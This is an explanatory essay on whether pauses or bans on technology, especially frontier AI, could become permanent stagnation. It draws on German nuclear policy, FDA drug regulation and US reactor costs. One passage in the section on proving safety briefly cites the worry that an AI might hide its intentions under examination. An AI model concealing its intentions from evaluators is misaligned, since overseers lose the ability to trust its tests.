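# Could deliberate restraint of technology harden into permanent stagnation?

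## What the worry claims, step by step

Technological restraint is any deliberate decision to hold back a technology, by law, treaty, regulation or professional norm. Most states have agreed not to make biological weapons, many countries forbid human cloning, and in 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons above ground. People debating such decisions mostly weigh the danger against the lost benefits. Fewer writers ask what happens to the restraint afterwards. The worst case they consider is a halt that begins with one dangerous technology, continues long after the danger has gone, spreads to technological progress in general and ends as a worldwide standstill that nobody can undo.

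People are now discussing this worst case because of proposals to pause or ban frontier AI, the most capable AI systems at a given time. Some of the interest in slowing down comes from the companies that build these systems. *The architecture of a pause* (Sloan, 2026) quotes a June statement by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. In September, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI said he hoped for voluntary slowdowns "until shared safety bars are established", as quoted in *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026). Two members of the US Congress, Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, have introduced a bill to halt data centre construction, which Leicht's *Press Play To Continue* treats as one version of an AI pause.

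### Kinds of restraint

A moratorium is a halt announced as temporary, with or without an end date. In the best-known scientific example, biologists voluntarily stopped certain experiments with recombinant DNA (genetic material joined from different organisms) in 1974 and soon resumed them.

A ban is a prohibition with no announced end. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids its members from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, and it has no expiry date.

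A de facto ban leaves a technology legal but stops it in practice. Nuclear power in the United States is the usual example. Companies could still apply to build reactors, but no reactor begun after 1978 was finished until 2023. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, an essay from a research group that studies the history and future of AI, attributes this gap to safety rules that made new plants uneconomic. Professional norms can have the same effect without a regulator. The essay's example is geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. No law explicitly forbids it, but scientists and activists have opposed it strongly enough to hold back even research.

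The nuclear case also illustrates a ratchet, a process in which restraint tightens more easily than it loosens. If a regulator adds a requirement after every accident and seldom withdraws one, the technology will become steadily more expensive and may end up effectively banned, even though no legislature voted for a ban.

General stagnation is a lasting halt or near-halt of technological progress across the whole economy, so losing one field does not count, however valuable that field is. "Permanent" here means lasting as long as civilisation does, so a hundred-year ban is not permanent.

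The difference matters to philosophers who study catastrophe. Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks*, distinguishes endurable harms, which people recover from or learn to cope with, from terminal ones, which kill their victims or irreversibly destroy their chance of the kind of life they aspire to. A century without some useful technology is endurable in this sense. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, counts it as an existential catastrophe if a civilisation survives but can never escape a terrible form, "with little or no value". A permanent standstill at today's living standards may not fit Ord's description, since many lives in it would be good. It comes closer to Bostrom's description of terminal harm, because it would rule out nearly everything people might still have achieved.

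### The four steps

Put as a chain, the worry runs like this:

1. A government, a group of states or a profession adopts a restraint on one technology because of some danger.
2. The restraint outlasts its reason. The danger passes, or a remedy appears, and the rule stays.
3. The restraint spreads from that technology to progress in general.
4. The resulting stagnation becomes worldwide and permanent.

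Evidence for adoption is plentiful. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas lists dozens of technologies that states delayed, abandoned or never built. Governments gave up most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all dropped radiological "death dust" weapons. Maas suspects there were more cases, because unbuilt weapons leave few traces. But cost, bureaucratic infighting and political instability ended many of these projects, and Maas finds genuine concern about risk, treaties or public opinion in only a few. His list is good evidence that states can forgo a promising technology, but weaker evidence that they will do so out of fear.

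Maas also reports that English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. If belief in a nonexistent law could hold back a useful machine for that long, a real law could presumably keep restricting a technology after the reason for it had gone.

Whether restraint persists depends most on whether it has an exit condition, a stated test or date that ends or loosens it. Pachocki's slowdowns have one, at least in outline, because they would last until the industry had shared safety standards. Other proposals deliberately have none. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligent AI to kill everyone, want a treaty of unlimited duration against it. Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that they still seem to favour building it eventually, after a very long delay. Somebody would then have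 to decide when the delay had been long enough.

The effects of banning one technology could spread to others in two ways. The first is contagion, where people apply the institutions and habits of mind that grew up around the first ban to other technologies. The second is dependence, where the rest of progress needs the banned technology. The essay *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* argues that AI is a case of dependence. Simple growth models predict that AI able to replace human labour would raise economic growth at least tenfold, so AI would come to drive most innovation, and stopping it would be "like halting technology itself". The essay compares this to pausing electricity in 1880.

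One commenter there disputes this and expects growth to exceed five percent a year even if AI stopped improving at its 2027 level, because industry would still be adapting existing systems for robots and other uses. Another gap in the argument from dependence is that a society that forgoes a future source of growth keeps the sources it already has, so a ban would feel like stagnation only compared with what the society might have had. The electricity comparison gets stronger the longer the world waits, as more of the economy comes to run on AI.

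The last step is that the standstill becomes permanent. One determined defector, meaning a state, firm or person that develops what others have agreed to forbid, would end it. Permanence therefore seems to require either a power strong enough to stop every defector or a world in which nobody wants to defect, and either condition would have to last indefinitely.

### Why the steps multiply

The worst case requires all four steps, so its probability is a product:

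P(permanent general stagnation) = P(adoption) × P(persistence) × P(spread) × P(closure)

"Closure" means that the stagnation becomes worldwide and permanent, and each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. To illustrate with invented numbers, if the chance of adoption is 50 percent, of persistence 40 percent, of spread 10 percent and of closure 5 percent, then adoption and persistence together have a probability of 20 percent. Adding spread lowers it to 2 percent, and adding closure lowers it to 0.1 percent.

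Multiplying the probabilities as if the steps were independent could understate the risk, because whatever produced the ban may also make the later steps more likely. If a mass movement against technology was behind the ban, one might put persistence at 80 percent, spread at 50 and closure at 30. With adoption still at 50 percent, the product is 6 percent, sixty times the earlier figure. These numbers are invented too, but the dependence between the steps is plausible. Bostrom thinks a moratorium based on pragmatic technical judgement would be less likely to become permanent than one produced by a political mobilisation that stigmatised the very idea of superintelligence.

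If a restraint is adopted but a later step fails, it can still do harm, but it doesn't cause permanent stagnation. When persistence fails, as with recombinant DNA, the result is a delay. When spread fails, the harm is limited to one field. The American economy kept growing and innovating through the decades in which hardly anyone built a reactor, though probably a little more slowly than it would have with cheap nuclear power. When closure fails, even a broad retreat stays local or ends. Ming China stopped its great ocean voyages in the early 1400s, but other countries still sailed. AI Impacts thinks China's decision delayed colonialism worldwide by about fifty years and may have altered the country's own development for centuries.

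### Who holds the worry

The investor Peter Thiel holds the most sweeping version of this worry and casts it in religious terms. In leaked recordings of a lecture series, which Fortune (2026) reported on in February, Thiel described the modern Antichrist as a "Luddite who wants to stop all science" and named the climate activist Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky as people of that type. Thiel has also argued that climate activism and AI scepticism foreshadow a one-world government able to freeze innovation. A later essay by Thiel and Sam Wolfe presents the Antichrist as a benevolent technocrat who uses talk of existential risk to justify sweeping authority. Fortune (2026) remarked in July that this figure looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Peter Thiel. Thiel's stake in the outcome does not make the argument wrong. But the version Fortune describes merges the four steps, treating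 a call for regulation as a sign of world government, and most of the doubt lies in the intermediate steps.

In *AI pause will likely backfire*, Belrose (2023) argues that enforcing a worldwide AI moratorium would require a global government, which would greatly raise the risk of permanent tyranny. On this account, the danger comes from the institutions that enforce the ban, which could outlast any interest in AI.

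The blogger Scott Alexander described a similar fear that does not depend on the ban spreading. In a 2023 passage that AI Impacts quotes, Alexander put the chance of death or severe decline within a century at more than 50 percent if AI never arrives. The reasons were engineered pandemics, economic stagnation, falling birth rates and decaying institutions, which Alexander had expected new technology to overtake before they became crises. In this account, the stagnation has other causes, and the ban blocks the technology expected to overcome it. Alexander also put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20 percent, and thought short, carefully tailored pauses could help.

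Bostrom's 2026 paper is the most careful statement of the worry about AI in particular. It lists fourteen ways a pause could do harm. In the last, a brief moratorium "calcifies into a de facto permaban" or gets extended indefinitely without anyone formally making it permanent. Bostrom suggests procrastination as one mechanism. The risk depends on who pauses. A leading company that pauses alone can wait only until a competitor catches up, so its pause tends to end by itself. A government moratorium can last longer than it should. A tightly enforced international prohibition carries the greatest risk of permanence, because it leaves nowhere for development to continue. Bostrom fears losing superintelligence rather than all technological progress, but expects a large share of future progress to come from it. The paper does not oppose all pauses, and in its models a short pause once the technology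 exists and before its full deployment is often the better choice.

### Barnett's forecast

Of all these writers, Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, came closest to giving a testable number for a long halt. In 2023 he put the chance at between 10 and 50 percent that society would impose legal restrictions on advanced AI that had no fixed, predictable expiry date and delayed its spread by more than ten years compared with laissez-faire. He used "advanced AI" to mean systems that could do nearly all human intellectual work for less than $25 per hour of equivalent human thought.

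Barnett saw three routes to such a halt.

- Governments could ban the technology outright, as many have done with human cloning and the editing of heritable genes.
- They could adopt a temporary moratorium and then extend it. Barnett's example is Germany, which announced a three-month nuclear moratorium after the Fukushima accident of 2011 and went on to phase out its nuclear plants altogether.
- They could write rules so strict that they amount to a ban, as with American nuclear power, where capacity has barely grown since 1990.

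Barnett describes the German moratorium as having become part of a broader agenda to close the plants, so it may have served people who already wanted that result. If so, it shows how a temporary measure can help people who want a lasting one, but it is poor evidence that temporary measures become permanent by accident.

The forecast concerns a long delay, not permanence. Barnett specified that the restrictions need not last forever, and a fifteen-year ban would satisfy both conditions. The forecast's probability covers the adoption step of the chain and some persistence, but not spread or closure, so citing it as the chance of permanent stagnation is a misreading. Barnett separately discussed a permanent halt, in which a stable world government might enforce the ban for centuries, until its subjects came to see technological stasis as natural and desirable. Barnett thought this scenario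 was worth mentioning but not particularly plausible.

Barnett argued that holding a ban on AI for more than a few decades would probably take a global police state, because AI promises such wealth to any country that defects and may become so cheap to develop. As Barnett acknowledged, this is a reason to fear a ban but also a reason to expect it to fail. The harder a ban is to enforce, the less likely it is to become permanent, but the more oppressive the world would have to be for it to last.

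In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) has since favoured speeding AI up, arguing that faster medical and economic progress would help billions of people now alive and that delay would do little for safety. Even so, Barnett would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of human extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one point.

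### The sceptics

Skeptics mostly dispute the third step. AI Impacts argues that regulation can stifle a single field while the rest of society keeps advancing, and that this is what ordinarily happens when a frightening technology faces strict rules. Its evidence covers halts of about fifty years, so it leaves largely open whether a halt could become permanent.

Some advocates of an AI ban also expect to keep it narrow. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty proposal, would restrict research into better AI methods. Its drafters hope for "negligible collateral damage outside of AI", but concede that the restriction may have to be fairly broad within the field. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, from the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, supports exemptions for medical AI that has adequate oversight and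 avoids dangerous generality. The better inspectors could tell permitted work from forbidden work, the more work a ban could allow. These are the intentions of people who want the ban, but later officials would decide what it covers.

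## Why lifting a restraint keeps being put off

A halt can last indefinitely even if everyone responsible for it means to end it. In a footnote to the 2026 paper on superintelligence, Bostrom suggests that hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to weigh imminent costs and benefits far more heavily than distant ones, could cause this. His example is someone who resolves to swim but balks at the cold water. Ordinary discounting, in which the future loses value at a steady rate, could explain this only if the rate were about 50 percent a minute, which is absurd for any other decision. People deciding whether to launch a powerful AI system might balk in the same way, thinking "not today" on each date they had set.

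### Always next year

Suppose that lifting a restraint causes 10 units of immediate harm, through disruption and political trouble, and brings 15 units of benefit a year later. Suppose also that the government counts any later harm or benefit at half its value, whether it comes in one year or two.

- Lifting today is worth −10 + 15/2 = −2.5.
- Lifting next year is worth (−10 + 15)/2 = +2.5.

So the government sincerely plans to lift the restraint next year. When next year comes, the cost of 10 is immediate again, the calculation gives the same result, and the government postpones again. A government that discounted at a steady 10 percent a year would value lifting the restraint today at about +3.6 and lifting it next year at about +3.3, so it would act today.

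A government that expects to break its own promise to lift the restraint later will still do nothing today, because it values lifting now at −2.5 and never lifting at 0. It would, however, vote today for a rule that lifted the restraint automatically next year. It would also lift the restraint today if waiting did enough immediate harm. If that harm were worth 6, waiting a year would be worth −3.5, which is worse than −2.5. Repeated delay is therefore most likely where the people in charge hardly notice the harm, for example when the loss is a medicine that nobody has invented yet.

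Bostrom presents this only as a theoretical possibility, and the swimmer is one person, not a government. But politicians could face a similar trade-off for different reasons. They would be blamed for an accident, while many of the benefits would arrive under their successors.

In Bostrom's second version, nobody is inconsistent, but the people who control the launch of superintelligence are always fairly young and healthy. They can expect to live for decades, so they prefer to wait for a safer system. Decades later they may want to go ahead, but by then a new cohort with its own reasons for delay has replaced them.

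The new cohort does need reasons, though, and in the simplest model in Bostrom's paper it would run out of them. The model assumes that people want to maximise their expected remaining years of life, that a successful launch would raise life expectancy to 1,400 years, and that the risk of catastrophe falls by a fixed proportion each year. It follows that they should launch once the risk has fallen to

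(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ and m₁ are the annual death rates before and after a successful launch, and r is the rate at which the risk falls. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, people with 40 years left to live should launch when it reaches about 19 percent, and people with 60 years left should wait until it reaches about 13 percent. Younger decision-makers wait longer, but the threshold doesn't move when similar people replace them. A risk that started at 50 percent would reach even the lower threshold in about 13 years. For the delay to be endless, each cohort would have to be more cautious than the last, or have some motive that the model leaves out.

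Bostrom also expects competition to prevent endless procrastination in most cases. The danger is greater if a single actor dominates, or if an international body has broad discretion over timing.

### When the exit requires proof

In 2023, Barnett gave another reason to expect a temporary moratorium on AI to continue by default. Governments would presumably want evidence of safety before lifting it, and Barnett saw no way to strictly prove that a new AI system was safe. Many people worried that an AI might hide its intentions even under close examination, in which case passing it would prove little. Without a breakthrough in understanding how these systems work inside, Barnett doubted that companies could meet such a standard within decades, or perhaps even centuries.

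How long a moratorium lasts depends on how safe systems must be shown to be before it ends. Bostrom models a safety test that a system fails with a probability equal to its true risk of causing a catastrophe. A system with a 95 percent risk will almost always fail. But if nobody changes the system between tests, one with a 20 percent risk will pass three in a row about half the time, and one with a 10 percent risk will do so about 73 percent of the time. Tests like these can identify a very dangerous system but can't show that a system is safe. A moratorium could end fairly soon if systems only had to stop looking very dangerous, but it might never end if they had to be proven safe. Bostrom adds that sensible criteria may be hard to specify precisely enough for a regulation.

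Authorities have often accepted less than proof of safety. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court refused to require that lawmakers exclude every threat from nuclear power with absolute certainty. It reasoned that such a standard would ignore the limits of human knowledge and rule out most uses of technology that need state approval. The court instead required that serious accidents be practically impossible according to current science, and held that citizens had to bear the remaining risk. Biologists also resumed recombinant DNA experiments under containment rules without first proving that the experiments were harmless.

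These precedents make Barnett's prediction less certain, but they may not apply to AI. Someone who thinks a single failure could kill everyone has much less reason to tolerate a residual risk. The German standard could also become stricter, because once scientists recognised a hazard, the state had to guard against it.

Regulators might not have to judge the whole technology at once. One advocate of a moratorium replied to Barnett that experts could clear particular kinds of AI as they became convinced each was safe, while the rest stayed restricted. The moratorium would then end gradually, though the last and most capable systems might stay restricted for a very long time.

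### When waiting makes the exit more frightening

Barnett's other argument is about overhang, the unused computing power, methods or knowledge that build up during a halt and could cause a sudden jump in capability when it ends. If companies stop training larger AI systems but engineers keep improving chips and methods, the first systems trained after the halt could be far more capable than the last ones before it. People would see this coming and might extend the halt because they feared the jump, which would make the jump larger.

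The build-up could be fast. Barnett cited estimates that the price of computing halves every two to three years, and that better methods halve the computing needed for a given result about every nine months. The second figure came from computer vision and was very uncertain. If both trends continued through a halt, training a system of a given ability would cost about a third as much after one year and about 1/400 as much after five.

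Fear of an overhang could turn procrastination into something firmer. Take the earlier example, but let the cost of lifting rise by 2 every year while the benefit stays at 15:

| Year | Cost of lifting now | Value of lifting now | Value of lifting next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | −2.5 | +1.5 |
| 1 | 12 | −4.5 | +0.5 |
| 2 | 14 | −6.5 | −0.5 |

For two years the government still intends to lift the restraint. By the third decision, it thinks that lifting the restraint even the following year would be a bad idea, so it now prefers a permanent ban, which it did not originally want.

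The benefits of lifting a halt might grow along with the downsides, because an overhang includes useful capability. The table is based on the assumption that only the downsides grow. A government that foresaw the growing downsides would also have good reason to end the halt early. The recombinant DNA moratorium was too short to show whether early lifting or continued delay is more likely.

The size of the overhang also depends on what the halt covers. A ban that included research into better methods, as the draft treaty on superintelligence would, should leave a smaller overhang. Even a ban on training alone might slow progress in chips and methods, because companies would have less reason to pay for improvements they couldn't use. Governments could raise the limit on the size of systems in steps. Barnett anticipated this but thought raising the limit very slowly could have much the same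 effect as an indefinite moratorium.

### Germany's three-month moratorium

Barnett gave German nuclear power as an example of a temporary halt that became lasting. It is a useful test because the competition Bostrom relies on was largely missing. France could sell Germany electricity from its own reactors, but it couldn't restart a German plant.

In 2002, well before the moratorium, a coalition of Social Democrats (SPD) and Greens passed a law to phase out nuclear power. According to *After Fukushima*, an account by the federal office for nuclear waste safety (BASE), the law banned new plants and gave each existing one an allowance of electricity to generate, based on an average lifetime of 32 years. The last reactor would have closed by 2021, according to the broadcaster DW.

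Angela Merkel's centre-right government loosened the law in December 2010, extending the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years, which would have kept some running until the mid-2030s. But the government kept the ban on new plants and, as BASE notes, remained committed in principle to the phase-out, treating nuclear power as a bridge to renewable energy.

The extension had been law for three months when an earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima plant in Japan on 11 March 2011. Three days later Merkel announced a three-month moratorium. *Japan Atomic Woes Trigger Policy Review in Germany* (Global Issues, 2011) quotes her as saying that Germany could not "go on as if nothing had happened". Operators shut down the seven oldest reactors for a safety review, and an eighth was already offline.

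In May the government's Reactor Safety Commission reported that German plants could withstand many severe hazards, although the idle ones would not survive being hit by an airplane. A separate ethics commission concluded that Germany could give up nuclear power within a decade. Parliament agreed by a large majority in June. The new law took effect on 6 August. It kept the eight idle reactors shut and set closing dates for the other nine, the last at the end of 2022. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine drove up energy prices, the government let the final three run until 15 April 2023.

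### Postponement or an older aim?

Merkel's government replaced the moratorium with a permanent law within five months, rather than repeatedly renewing it because the time never seemed right to lift it. The law largely restored the 2002 plan, and the last reactors closed about two years later than scheduled under that plan. In March 2011, according to The Local, Merkel spoke of needing "a reasonable phaseout", while the SPD's Sigmar Gabriel called for a return to the older law.

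Germany's reactors stayed shut even though a European Union safety review, or stress test, found the country's plants highly robust. The review took place in the second half of 2011, according to the German Environment Ministry's *Developments in Germany following the nuclear disaster in Japan*, and parliament had already voted for the phase-out by then. The government argued more broadly that if a country as technologically advanced as Japan could not prevent an accident like Fukushima, nuclear power itself was in question.

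The older aim therefore explains most of the outcome, but without the moratorium, or some other reaction to Fukushima, the 2010 extension might have survived and several reactors would probably still be running. The moratorium took the oldest plants offline while the accident dominated public debate and regional elections were approaching, which gave supporters of the phase-out an unusually good opportunity to make it law.

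### Regret without reversal

Since the last nuclear plants closed, German leaders have come closer to the pattern of wanting to lift a restraint but not doing so. heise online's *Bundestag* reports that just under a year after the last shutdowns, parliament rejected a motion by the conservative CDU/CSU, then in opposition, to delay dismantling the final three plants. Before the 2025 election the CDU still talked of reactivating some reactors, but the plan was dropped during coalition talks with the SPD, according to Brussels Signal's *Merz says Germany’s nuclear phaseout ‘irreversible’ but experts disagree* (2026).

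The CDU's Friedrich Merz, now Germany's chancellor, has called the closure of the last reactors a "serious strategic mistake", Defence24 reported, but in March 2026 he described the phase-out as irreversible. Part of the obstacle is that a reversal would need the votes of the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD), a party Merz refuses to work with, according to DW's *Germany won't return to nuclear power, chancellor says* (2026).

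In May a Bundestag committee recommended rejecting an AfD motion for an expert commission on restarting closed nuclear reactors (*Einsetzung einer Expertenkommission zur Prüfung der Wiederinbetriebnahme abgeschalteter Kernkraftwerke*). The SPD, the Greens, the Left and the CDU/CSU all supported the recommendation. The CDU/CSU may have opposed the motion because it came from the AfD, so the vote is weak evidence of the party's views on nuclear power.

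The procrastination model assumes that everyone wants the restraint to end, but the SPD wants to keep Germany's ban on nuclear power. Its environment minister, Carsten Schneider, argues that nuclear power is risky, has already cost taxpayers billions and still depends on state support when better alternatives exist. The ban persists mainly because the parties still disagree about it and the SPD, as a member of the governing coalition, can block its repeal.

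The model with rising costs fits better, because German engineers are dismantling the unused reactors rather than accumulating an overhang of them. In October 2025 the utility RWE blew up two cooling towers at the Gundremmingen plant. *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reported that in June 2026 a group of former plant managers told the government a restart was still technically feasible. They relied on a study, prepared with the pro-nuclear group Nuklearia, which concluded that up to 14 reactors could be modernised. The people who wrote the study have an interest in that conclusion, and the managers conceded that the plants' operators did not want to restart them under current rules.

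Pressure to reconsider has continued. In November an expert council at the think tank R21 called for a larger role for nuclear power, according to Euronews' *Kernenergie* (2026). Heatmap News' *Europe’s Tilt Back Toward Nuclear Is Almost Complete* (2026) treats Germany as the big open question as other European countries return to nuclear power. The restart study assumes that dismantling will stop in January 2027 and projects that a restart will remain possible for several years after that. But the longer demolition continues, the more of each plant a future government would have to rebuild.

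## How safety regulation can tighten until it works as a ban

Unlike Germany's parliament, the US Congress never voted to close the country's reactors. Many critics blame the safety regulator for the long gap in American reactor construction. Their explanation starts with two mistakes that any regulator can make.

| Mistake | Who suffers | What the public sees | What the regulator faces |
|---|---|---|---|
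| Approving a harmful product | People who used it | Known victims and a product to blame | Hearings, lawsuits, lost careers |
| Refusing or delaying a useful product | People it would have helped | Very little, because nobody can say who they are | Usually nothing |

*What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) adds that regulators get little credit when a product they approved works well. Officials therefore have much to lose and little to gain from approving a product.

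Suppose that approving a harmful product and refusing a useful one would each cause society a loss of 100 units. A regulator who cared equally about both losses would approve anything more likely to be useful than harmful. Now suppose the regulator feels the whole loss from a bad approval but only a tenth of the loss from a bad refusal. If p is the chance that the product is harmful, the regulator approves only when 100p is less than 10(1 − p), or when p is below about 9 percent.

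That calculation explains why standards are strict, but not why they would keep getting stricter. For that, accidents must also keep prompting new rules, and old rules must stay in place. Old rules stay partly because an official who relaxes one takes a personal risk. Critics will blame the change for the next accident, whether or not it was the cause. The economist Robin Hanson makes a similar point about regulators who break with their foreign colleagues: "they’ll be blamed far more for failures if they deviate" (quoted in Cochrane 2020, *Growth and regulation*).

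Companies push the other way, since they lose money on every refusal. They should push least when a technology benefits everyone but its builder bears the costs. Much of the gain from replacing coal with nuclear power would have been better public health, and Korzekwa points out that no utility could easily turn that into income. Korzekwa sees no particular reason for people to assign blame differently for AI, but is unsure whether an AI regulator would have the same incentives.

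### Drug approval after 1962

American drug law is the classic test of this theory. Around 1960, doctors in many countries prescribed thalidomide to pregnant women, and it caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not approved it, because the reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking the manufacturer for more evidence. President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal, an honor that officials seem rarely, if ever, to receive for approving a drug quickly.

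Congress tightened the drug law in 1962. Companies already had to show that a new drug was safe, and now they also had to prove that it worked. A brief from the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago treats this requirement as the central change. The amendments also ended a system in which an application took effect automatically unless the FDA objected in time.

A test of whether thalidomide worked would not have revealed that it was dangerous. The libertarian Cato Institute (2024) cites two drug researchers who concluded that the 1962 amendments would not have kept the drug off the American market. So the disaster helped to pass a rule aimed mainly at a different problem, much as Fukushima helped the supporters of an older German plan.

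In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated how much the amendments had reduced the number of new drugs. He built a statistical model of how many new drugs companies introduced each year before 1962, then used it to project how many they would have introduced afterwards under the old law. According to *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), a critical account of the agency, the model projected 41 a year. The actual average from 1963 to 1970 was 16.

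Peltzman found that the share of ineffective drugs among new ones had not dropped, which suggests that the missing drugs were not just the useless ones. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a profile in a libertarian magazine, lists his other findings: the amendments doubled the cost of developing a drug, added $50 million a year to what consumers paid by weakening competition, and caused a net loss of $300–400 million a year from sickness and death that the missing drugs could have prevented.

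Critics objected that the law might not have caused the decline. Drug introductions had begun to fall before the amendments took effect, and they fell in other countries too. Companies may have already made the easier discoveries in the 1940s and 1950s, and thalidomide would have made them more careful under any law. Britain is a useful, if rough, comparison because it at first reviewed new drugs only for safety. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about threefold in Britain and about sixfold in the United States. By that comparison, other causes account for a large part of the decline, but the American law probably made it considerably worse.

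Peltzman's calculation also left out the risks of what patients take while they wait for an approved drug. Mulligan (2021) argues in *Peltzman Revisited* that they often turn to treatments outside the FDA's control, which may be unsafe or useless. Strict approval therefore exposes some people to the harms it is meant to prevent.

Even if all of Peltzman's numbers were right, the amendments' requirement to prove that a drug works has not become a ban in more than sixty years. Companies could still make large profits from a successful drug, so they kept paying for the trials. The FDA approved 55 new drugs in 2023, more than in a typical year before 1962, although the industry now spends far more on each one.

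### How the standard loosened in 2020

The asymmetry between the two mistakes depends on the victims of delay being invisible. During the Covid-19 pandemic they were visible, because governments published the number of deaths every day. Pfizer and BioNTech applied for emergency authorisation of their vaccine on 20 November 2020, and the FDA granted it three weeks later. It gave full approval in August 2021.

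A product meets the emergency standard if it may be effective and its known and potential benefits outweigh its risks. This standard requires less evidence than full approval, though the vaccine makers still had to run trials with tens of thousands of volunteers. Mulligan judges that the faster approvals brought unprecedented net benefits because they improved health and changed the course of the whole economy.

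The FDA shortened the approval timetable for Covid-19 vaccines, but the review boards that must approve research on people did not relax their ethical standards. Nobody ran a human challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers, until after regulators had approved several vaccines based on ordinary trials. A challenge trial can give an answer much sooner than waiting for people to catch the disease. Korzekwa estimates that such trials might have brought the vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives.

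Congress had also created the emergency route in 2004, so the FDA did not have to rewrite its normal standard in 2020, and ordinary drugs still had to meet it afterwards. Generic drugs, which are cheap copies of medicines whose patents have run out, are a better example of lasting change. Mulligan describes how the government lowered the barriers to making them in connection with a 2017 law. More manufacturers entered the market and prices fell. Mulligan calculates that the easier rules discouraged innovation somewhat, but that consumers gained more than enough to make up for it. Mulligan also sees the clear influence of Peltzman's findings on both the generic and the vaccine decisions. If that is right, research helped to loosen the rules about 45 years after it appeared.

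### "As low as reasonably achievable"

Nuclear regulation has a mechanism that drug approval lacks. American rules set maximum radiation doses for workers and the public. As Pappas (2026) explains in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*, operators must also keep trying to reduce doses below those limits, to levels that are "as low as reasonably achievable", a principle known as ALARA.

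The American Institute of Physics traces ALARA, the rule that radiation doses be kept "as low as reasonably achievable", to an assumption about how radiation causes cancer. Under this assumption, called the linear no-threshold model, the added risk is proportional to the dose all the way down to zero, so half the dose carries half the added risk and no dose is completely safe. If small doses did no harm, there would be no health reason to reduce them further.

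Suppose a plant gives each of its 10,000 neighbours 10 millirem a year, about as much as a chest X-ray. The total is 100 person-rem a year, which is the dose per person multiplied by the number of people. The owner can install filters, each of which costs $20,000 a year and halves the remaining dose. The first filter prevents 50 person-rem a year, the second 25, the third 12.5, and so on. Under the health model, every filter prevents some harm, so the only limit on how many the owner must install is the word "reasonably", which somebody has to interpret.

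One way is to put a price on the harm. In 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, told companies to value each person-rem at $1,000 when choosing equipment to limit radioactive releases. At that price, the first two filters are worth buying because they prevent $50,000 and $25,000 of harm a year, but the third is not because it prevents only $12,500. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists is therefore right that ALARA allows trade-offs and does not demand the lowest possible dose at any cost (McDermott 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power*).

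Without a firm price, the meaning of "reasonable" can change. If inspectors take it to mean whatever the best plants have achieved, they will expect other plants to match every improvement. If they take it to mean whatever the owner can afford, they can require an owner who saves money on a cheaper reactor to spend it on filters. Justin Friedman, a nuclear energy consultant, told McDermott that ALARA had created a "moving target". Katy Huff, a former assistant secretary for nuclear energy, agreed that the rule could be hard to apply but expected the NRC to clarify the word "reasonable" rather than drop the principle.

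Scientists also dispute the model behind the radiation rules. Pappas notes that cancers caused by low doses of radiation are very hard to distinguish from other cancers. Korzekwa has the impression that scientific opinion does not favour the NRC's health models. This probably overstates the opposition, since the US National Academies concluded in 2006 that the evidence was consistent with a linear relationship between dose and cancer risk, with no threshold.

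Regulators around the world adopted ALARA, including in countries that went on building reactors, which weakens it as an explanation for the American standstill. It also deals mostly with routine exposure, while much of a reactor's cost comes from preventing rare accidents. The NRC did not always tighten its rules when it could have. The International Commission on Radiological Protection recommends that workers receive no more than 2 rem a year on average. The American limit is 5 rem, and the NRC decided against matching the lower figure because workers' doses were already below it and new rules would be costly. Since the 1980s, the agency has also generally had to show that a new requirement for an existing plant would make it substantially safer, by enough to justify the cost.

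### What made American reactors expensive

In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor as reactor regulator, expected nuclear power to supply 55.8 percent of American electricity by 2000. The share has been about 20 percent since the late 1980s, according to AI Impacts. Korzekwa blames safety oversight for a tenfold increase in the cost of building plants. The economist Cochrane endorses a similar claim about overregulation but concedes that "Quantifying the damage of regulation is awfully hard."

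The timing supports part of this. Most technologies become cheaper as companies build more of them, and reactors did at first. Around 1970, their costs began to rise in the United States and, much more slowly, in France. Korzekwa argues that regulation and public opposition raised costs both directly and by reducing the number of plants built, which gave engineers fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply.

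In *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016), Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus tested whether rising costs were a general feature of nuclear power. They compared the overnight costs of 349 reactors in seven countries, 58 percent of all those ever built. Overnight costs leave out interest, as if a plant were built in a single night. In the United States, the cost per kilowatt of capacity rose from under $1,000 for some reactors begun in the late 1960s to as much as $11,000 for some that were still unfinished in 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Costs rose much less in most of the other countries, and in South Korea they fell.

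South Korea has a nuclear regulator and applies ALARA, yet its later reactors cost less than its early ones, which suggests that safety rules need not make reactors unaffordable. But Korea also built the same few designs repeatedly, through one state-owned utility and almost without a break, so it is hard to tell whether lighter regulation or steady practice kept costs down. The cost figures also came from the industry, and a scandal over forged safety certificates in 2012 and 2013 raised doubts about how strictly Korean builders had followed the rules.

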